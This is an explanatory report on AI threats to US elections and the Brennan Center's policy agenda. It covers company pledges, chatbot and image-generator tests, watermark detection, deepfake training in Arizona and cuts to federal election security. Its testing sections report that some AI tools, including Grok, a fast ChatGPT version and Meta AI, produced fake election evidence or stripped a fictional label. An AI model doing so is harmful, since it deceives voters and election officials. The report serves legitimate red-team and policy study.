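The Center had already seen technology companies make voluntary commitments. In February 2024, companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* at the Munich Security Conference. The 27 signers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They made eight commitments: to develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive AI election content, respond to it, share methods across the industry, tell the public what they were doing, work with outside experts, and educate voters.

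A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) graded the companies on their own reports, which the Center accepted without checking. The companies had three chances to report: in response to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, in an update for the accord's website that September, and in response to a request from the Center in December. The Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met in each report, and used the best of the three ratings as the final score.

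Even on those terms, the companies' reporting was patchy. While 85 percent of them sent Warner something, fewer than half used either of the other two chances to report, and only 12 answered the Center. On average, the reports addressed 66.4 percent of the commitments. Six companies replied every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Some answers had little substance. X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures.

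The scores measure companies' reporting more than their conduct. According to the appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had filed no report at all. Amazon sent nothing for the website and so was rated as failing all eight commitments in that round, yet the Brennan Center's table of final scores shows it meeting five. A company could also earn a good grade with a detailed letter that nobody verified.

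The Center concluded that voluntary promises cannot replace enforceable rules. It proposed that any future accord include independent audits, paid for from a common fund and supervised by outside experts. The Center already favored regulation, but its complaint about missing reports doesn't depend on that preference, because the companies had promised transparency and many sent nothing.

In February 2025, the Munich Security Conference held a roundtable on the accord with 25 representatives of companies, governments and civil society. Norden told Hendrix that by August 2026 he could no longer find the accord's website or any recent reporting on it. He thought the companies were no longer being held to it because the political climate had changed.

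### Six chatbots and the stolen election

Between February and August 2026, the Center tested AI products. Norden had feared that chatbots would become a new source of election lies because they tend to flatter users and give in when pressed. One of the researchers described the method in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed 2026). Drawing on the biographies and social media posts of real election deniers, the team put common falsehoods about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens to six chatbots, and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed.

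All six rejected every conspiracy theory. They often praised the user's patriotism or sympathized with the suspicion before giving the evidence against it. Norden thought this approach might persuade people better than scorn.

The details were less reliable. Half of the chatbots' answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A third had a factual error, and a third had a broken link or a misleading citation, so about one in six had both. Claude, for example, firmly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to Justice Department and CISA pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

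Other researchers found much the same. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that studies extremism and disinformation, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time. Muse Spark and Gemini hedged most often, in 22 and 18 percent of their responses to such claims. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

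These are good results for old lies, which fact-checkers have spent years rebutting. Norden argued that new conspiracy theories mostly reuse old themes, which is probably right for claims about mail ballots or voting machines. But that does not help with a new accusation against one candidate. The Council on Foreign Relations reported the day before the election that Google and Microsoft tools had repeated the false claims about Talarico. Those tools had no such body of rebuttals to draw on.

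The results also bear on the liability proposal. A company that fears lawsuits over wrong answers could have its chatbot refuse all election questions, which would prevent mistakes but also stop the chatbot from rebutting lies. A duty of reasonable care would need to allow for a chatbot that corrects a lie but gets a minor detail wrong.

### Fake ballots, fake memos

The same companies did far worse with pictures, video and sound. Every media tool the Center tested produced convincing fakes. Ahmed's examples include a person pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions. Some tools added unrequested government seals or real officials. Norden noted that the writing inside the images, which might have exposed a fake a few years ago, was now very convincing.

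The safeguards were uneven. Most chatbots refused to write 100 prompts that the researchers could use in any generator to create fake evidence. Grok wrote them, and its reply noted that its rules did not list election disinformation among disallowed activities. One version of ChatGPT would only produce a fake Homeland Security memo if it was marked as fictional, but a faster version would remove the mark. Other tools seemed to cooperate but left out the incriminating detail, a precaution that Ahmed considered too easy to reverse.

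In October, two weeks before the midterms, the Center repeated its image tests. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reported real safety improvements at only one of six companies. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) gives some of the detail, and Ahmed gives the rest:

| Tool | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
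| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes; its fast version was laxer than its slow one | Answered election-fraud requests with cartoons; for the fake memo, the fast version drew a cartoon and the slow one refused |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark; an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
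| The other three | Made convincing fakes | Changed little |

OpenAI's change matters for policy mainly because it shows that a company can tighten these safeguards within months. If legislatures adopted a duty of reasonable care, lawyers suing another developer would surely cite the change.

The companies' public plans mostly address what happens after AI content is made. EconoTimes reports that Meta published an election plan in February under which it keeps an Election Operations Center running and uses C2PA and other industry signals to label AI material it detects on its platforms. These measures could help once someone uploads a picture to Facebook, but they do not stop Meta AI from making the picture. OpenAI also looks for misuse after it happens. In October it announced that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated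 stories in news outlets.

The Center's tests show what a determined user can get from these tools, but not how often an ordinary request would succeed, whether anyone circulated similar images, or whether voters believed them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by October 26, but its count doesn't establish how many of them involved AI. These findings therefore don't answer Simon and Altay's objection that a larger supply of fakes need not mean a larger audience.

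### Marks that only their maker can read

Voters who doubt a picture may well ask a chatbot about it. When the Center tried this, most chatbots failed to recognize AI-made images, including their own. Some described the fakes as photographs of real events and credited them to photographers. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported a case from the Philippines in which a chatbot failed to identify a viral picture of a lawmaker as fake, though it had generated the picture itself. In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested chatbots on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora without the visible watermark. Grok failed to identify them as AI-made 95 percent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent.

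Once fakes look real, a chatbot needs better evidence than a picture's appearance, such as the provenance information that California's AI Transparency Act requires. The act took effect on August 2, 2026, after a 2025 amendment postponed it and added duties for large platforms, sites that host AI systems, and camera makers, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must put provenance information in images, video and audio, though not text, and offer detection tools. In Local News Matters' *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026), Eddan Katz of the start-up Encypher says the aim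 is for the technology to record what it makes, so that others can check for that record instead of guessing.

Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots did not check for the new labels. According to Norden, only Gemini read the metadata after August 2, and it improved as a result. It also became more careful, reporting what the file contained and advising users to consult other sources.

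The companies' own detectors were no better. In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven had no dedicated public detector, Compliance Week reported, and only one of the available detectors recognized every image from its own company's generator.

Even with better compliance, California's law would have a gap, because it requires a company to mark its images but lets it use a mark that no other company's tool can read. Amazon told Warner in 2024 that its watermark checker worked only on images from its own Titan generator, and the law still allows this. A voter who receives a picture of ballot stuffing doesn't know which generator made it. If Google's detector finds no Google watermark, the picture may still have come from ChatGPT, Grok or an open-weight model that adds no mark. To rule out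 the major generators, the voter would have to find and try each company's detector, and few people will do that before they vote.

Norden wants a common standard, or at least tools that can read marks across companies, and he wants chatbots to tell users what they cannot determine. C2PA already provides a shared format for provenance data. A shared reader for hidden watermarks, which survive screenshots better than that data does, is the harder task. Companies have a reason to resist it, because anyone who can test for a watermark can also keep editing a picture until the test no longer finds one. But California already requires each of them to offer the public a free detector, so they have to manage that risk regardless.

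## How would it prepare election offices?

Labels and watermarks mainly help voters, but attackers can also use fakes to trick election officials into handing over a password or closing a polling place. The Brennan Center's plan for local offices calls for ordinary security habits, more money, and rules for the AI products that offices buy. Much of the plan relied on CISA, whose election work the Trump administration has since cut back.

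### Attacks on election offices

In phishing, someone poses as a trusted sender to obtain a password or get the recipient to open a harmful file. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russian military intelligence tried this on more than 100 American election officials in 2016, posing as a voting-technology company. With AI, an attacker can write a different message for each official, using accurate personal details from stolen databases and social media posts. In one of the paper's scenarios, a fake email tells staff to set up two-factor authentication, and a careful employee might comply because the request looks like good security.

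Attackers can use voice cloning to try the same trick by telephone. They can also overwhelm an office with calls and records requests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, a presentation to California legislators, Howard described AI callers who give names from the real voter rolls and ask routine questions until nobody else can get through. In her version of the records-request flood, each request is worded slightly differently and so needs its own reply. Staff can't ignore the calls or the requests, since any of them might come from a real voter. The Center wants lawmakers to pay for better CAPTCHAs on election websites, and States United's *Artificial Intelligence and the 2024 Election* suggests posting some records in advance.

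Copying an office's website is even easier. In January 2026, people registered about 1,300 web domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Campaigns and civic groups register such names too, so the count does not measure fraud, but with so many similar names, a fake would be hard to spot by its name.

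AI can also find weaknesses in software. When Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos could find flaws that expert researchers miss, Derek Tisler of the Brennan Center argued in The Fulcrum's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* that the new threat differed from earlier ones in degree, not kind. Officials had spent a decade preparing for attacks by hostile governments, and they had backups. Nearly every vote now has a paper record, whereas in 2016 a quarter of votes were cast on machines that kept none. Paper records are a good answer to fears about altered vote totals, because officials can count them. Tisler's argument is less reassuring about registration databases and results websites, where an attack could cause long lines or a false report of the winner before anyone restored the correct data.

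### The Arizona exercise

On December 15 and 16, 2023, Arizona Secretary of State Adrian Fontes, who oversees the state's elections, held a tabletop exercise, in which people rehearse their response to a simulated emergency. The Brennan Center helped design it with the Elections Group, which advises election officials, and the Institute for the Future, which made the deepfakes used in it. More than 150 election workers attended, according to Scripps News' *Arizona's secretary of state trains election officials on threats from AI deepfakes*. They came from 14 of the state's 15 counties, and police, vendors, CISA and the National Guard also took part. OpenAI and Microsoft attended too, according to CyberScoop's *Training days* (2024).

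In a deepfake video, Fontes appeared to welcome everyone and wish them luck, and the audience did not notice that it was fake. The organizers then put most participants into ten teams, each with a fictional county and a budget too small to buy all the protection on offer. A team that bought anti-phishing training escaped the phishing attack but might then have no money for a backup communications system.

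Over the two days, the teams heard a cloned voice of a state official order polling places to stay open, citing a nonexistent court order. Another cloned voice asked for the passwords to voter registration databases. They also saw a fake picture of the state's information security chief planting a bomb at a ballot printer, and a post, apparently from Fontes, warning that immigration officers would be near the polls. The tools used to make these were all free or cheap. By the second day, many participants were asking callers for credentials and checking messages in group chats with the secretary of state's office. Nobody believed the fake Fontes when he reappeared to say that he would watch his son play hockey on the frozen lake behind his Phoenix house.

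Some Arizona election officials changed their habits after training with deepfakes. After seeing a deepfake of herself speaking German and Chinese, Pinal County recorder Dana Lewis cut down her list of Facebook friends and began posting photos that showed only part of her face, according to Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024). Constance Hargrove, the elections director in Pima County, told her staff to come to her office and check with her if an email didn't sound like her. The training also taught workers to agree on code words and to call back anyone whose message seemed suspicious.

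Calling back is probably the most useful of these habits. Waldman (2024), in *The Danger of Deepfakes to Democracy*, describes a caller who sounds like the secretary of state and orders a polling place to close an hour early. A worker who calls the secretary's office will soon learn the order is false. Calling back also guards against too much suspicion. Judges sometimes extend voting hours, and a worker who took Lewis's summary of the exercise's lesson, "Trust no one", literally might dismiss a genuine order and turn away people entitled to vote. The worker needs to use a number the office already has, because a number in the message may reach the impostor.

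The evidence that the exercise worked is mostly participants' own comments, which do not show how they would do on a busy Election Day months later. The exercise also reached only one state. Norden acknowledged that the organizers could not train every official before November, so they published their advice as a planning guide. When CNN asked all 50 states about deepfakes in 2024, 33 answered, and fewer than half of those named a specific training, policy or program, CyberScoop reported.

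Training of this kind also has a drawback. David Triplett, the elections manager of Ramsey County, Minnesota, wondered in the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* whether so much talk about AI was making people distrust elections. One way to limit that is to keep officials focused on running elections. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024), based on exercises in five states, treats deepfakes of politicians as largely outside election officials' responsibilities, but advises them to "flood the zone" with correct information when someone spreads falsehoods about how to vote.

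### Proving that a message is genuine

Voters cannot call to verify every notice they receive, so the Center wants offices to make their real messages easier to recognize. Only government bodies can register a web address ending in .gov, which gives voters a simple rule to remember. Verified social media accounts are weaker evidence, because some platforms sell verification to anyone. Harris and colleagues advise offices to open accounts on the major platforms even if they never plan to post, link each one to the .gov site, and search regularly for impostors. They also tell staff to practice posting a correction until it takes under 30 minutes to put it on every account and the website.

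Digital signatures offer stronger proof that a document is authentic. An office keeps one secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the secret key and the document to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. If someone changes the polls' closing time in a signed document from 7 p.m. to 5 p.m., the check fails. Panditharatne and colleagues want CISA and state agencies to test such tools with election offices, along with provenance data for official pictures and video.

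A forger can leave an election office's signature off a fake notice. Only people who know that the office signs its notices will see the missing signature as a warning, and few voters will check. Local reporters are more likely to, which is one reason to build relationships with them before an election. The agenda also calls for voter education campaigns that explain .gov addresses, signatures and official watermarks.

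### What it would cost

Many local offices have no cybersecurity specialist. At least seven states have hired "cyber navigators", experts who visit local offices, look for weaknesses and help fix them. Illinois spends about $1.1 million a year on ten of them for its 102 counties. The Center applied the same ratio to the country's 3,143 counties and county equivalents and arrived at 308 experts, at $110,000 each.

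| Proposal | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber navigators | 308 experts at $110,000 | $34 million a year |
| Replacing outdated voting equipment | A separate Center estimate from 2024 | Over $200 million, once |
| Voter education about AI | $0.61 for each active registered voter | $126 million per campaign |

The first year would therefore cost at least $360 million. Four years of navigators, with one round of new equipment and one education campaign, would cost about $462 million. The Center is asking for more than double the roughly $200 million in federal election security money that states received in the four years before the 2024 election, but well under the $805 million that Congress provided in the four years before that. A separate four-year, $1 billion federal program of cybersecurity grants to state and local governments, which began in 2021, makes up for part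 of the drop.

The estimates are rough. The education figure comes from campaigns that states ran during the pandemic in 2020, but the agenda's text refers to 23 states and its endnote to 12. The navigator figure is probably low, because it is based on the number of counties, and in some states cities and towns run elections. With nearly 10,000 local election officials nationwide, each navigator would have to help more than 30. The total also leaves out signature tools, new CAPTCHAs, audits and vendor oversight.

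One vendor may supply many counties, so a single break-in can spread. Panditharatne and colleagues want a federal agency to set binding security standards for the vendors themselves, including rules on their use of AI, then certify them and keep reviewing their practices. The EAC could start some of this under its existing powers, but a full mandate would need an act of Congress.

### AI inside the office

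In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 16 percent of local election officials said they used AI in their work, up from 5 percent in 2024. They used it mostly to draft social media posts and make graphics. Vendors of AI products had approached 19 percent. The share who want government guidance on AI rose from 31 to 46 percent over the same two years, and 63 percent worried that AI would make their job harder or more dangerous. Only 834 of the 8,760 officials invited replied, so officials who care about these subjects may be overrepresented even after weighting.

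The 16 percent figure may also leave out older tools such as signature-matching software for mail ballots, which officials may think of as part of a scanner. Panditharatne and colleagues note that the software's accuracy varies widely, and they cite studies that found higher rejection rates for ballots from young first-time mail voters and from older, disabled and nonwhite voters.

If the software wrongly flagged 3 percent of the genuine signatures in a county with 50,000 mail ballots, it would put 1,500 valid ballots in doubt. Under the Center's rules, the software could not reject any of them. A team from both parties would review each flagged ballot and have to agree before rejecting it, and the office would then give the voter a chance to fix the problem. Independent auditors would check the software's error rates, partly because reviewers who see a machine get most cases right may stop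 looking closely. Truthout's *Poll Finds Election Officials Fear for Their Safety, Political Interference* reports that Pima County uses AI to find mail ballots that lack a signature. A task like this carries less risk because a person can confirm the answer at a glance.

The Center would apply similar rules to software that helps maintain voter rolls. A person would have to review every AI-assisted decision to remove a voter, and outside auditors would test the system. The Center does not trust vendors to certify their own products. Panditharatne and colleagues write that AI vendors have misled officials about how reliable their products are, and they cite EagleAI, software that conservative activists developed to look for voter fraud. In October 2023 the Center and other groups wrote to the elections board of Columbia County, Georgia, about a contract for EagleAI.

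The agenda proposes banning bots from filing private citizens' voter challenges and requiring challengers to have firsthand knowledge that a voter is ineligible. The second rule is better because anyone can get around a ban on bots by printing the forms and signing them by hand. They would still lack firsthand knowledge if all they had was a list of database matches, whatever software produced it. Election offices could still use official records to find voters who have died or moved.

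When a tool goes wrong, other offices using the same product need to know. The agenda therefore proposes a national database of AI incidents, including accidents as well as attacks, run by the EAC, CISA or both.

The Center has also advised offices against letting generative chatbots answer constituents' questions. The factual errors in its 2026 chatbot tests mostly support that advice, and Norden told Hendrix that wrong information about how or where to vote remained a worry. But the tests covered general-purpose chatbots, not a narrower tool that retrieves an approved answer from the office's own website and links to it. Such a tool might be safe enough after an audit, and the agenda does not rule one out, since it calls for audits of systems that give out polling places and hours. An open-ended chatbot is harder to defend on an official site, because voters have good reason to trust what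 they read there. Voters will still ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, so offices also need accurate, up-to-date pages that those chatbots can find.

### After CISA's retreat

The agenda gave CISA a role in almost everything, from training and signature tools to audits, vendor oversight and the incident database. Before the 2024 election the agency had led thousands of security assessments and training sessions for election offices. By August 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its workforce, according to PBS News' *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*, and the FBI had also reduced its election security work. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, told NOTUS in *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* that his state had received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026.

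The administration disputes that it has abandoned the states. A Homeland Security spokesperson told NOTUS that CISA's budget under President Biden had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering", and that the agency was now focused on its legal mission. Missouri's Republican secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said he was not concerned. But California state officials said CISA had given little if any help with a special election in November 2025, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

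New money for CISA would not repair this quickly. Norden told Hendrix that a lot of election officials "wouldn't take it", because they no longer trust the federal government and the people they used to work with have gone. When someone hacked an Arizona elections portal in 2025, for example, Fontes told only state authorities, according to Latest News Todays' *State officials say the Trump administration has been absent on election security*. This distrust also undermines the Center's plan for vendors, because a federal agency that approved election companies would now answer to an administration that many officials suspect of wanting to control elections.

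States have replaced some of the federal support they lost. Minnesota hired private firms to run its security tests and exercises, and Colorado built its own threat monitoring. Several states now pay fees to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes warnings between states and which the federal government used to fund. Arizona State University opened an AI and elections lab, much as the agenda had proposed, and helped produce CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), a guide for election staff. Little of this may reach small offices, though. In the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), 75 percent of local officials said their state or local government had given them nothing extra to make up for the federal cuts.

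Federal intelligence on foreign threats is the hardest service for states to replace. Secretary of State Steve Simon told NOTUS that Minnesota had found substitutes for almost every federal service but could not buy briefings on those threats. DiMolfetta (October 2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened just as AI was making deception cheaper for foreign operatives.

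### The November 2026 midterms

Election Day still went smoothly. Huseman (2026), in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly*, found small glitches and few major problems, and Fifield and Elkind (2026), in *Voting Experts Feared "Chaos" on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, described a mostly routine day. But technical glitches, fake ballot stories and misleading posts fed false claims of fraud online, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Midterm Polls* (2026). Simon and Altay had pointed out that such claims don't require AI.

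The calm is only weak evidence that offices can handle AI deception. Officials had most feared federal actions, such as sending agents to the polls or seizing voting machines. Experts also thought that decisive margins had helped, according to Huseman's *Election officials prepared for the worst* (2026). A close race would have given people more reason to circulate fakes during the count. A phishing email that a clerk deletes doesn't make the news, and an office may not discover a stolen password for months. The Center's proposed incident database would at least give researchers some cases to count.
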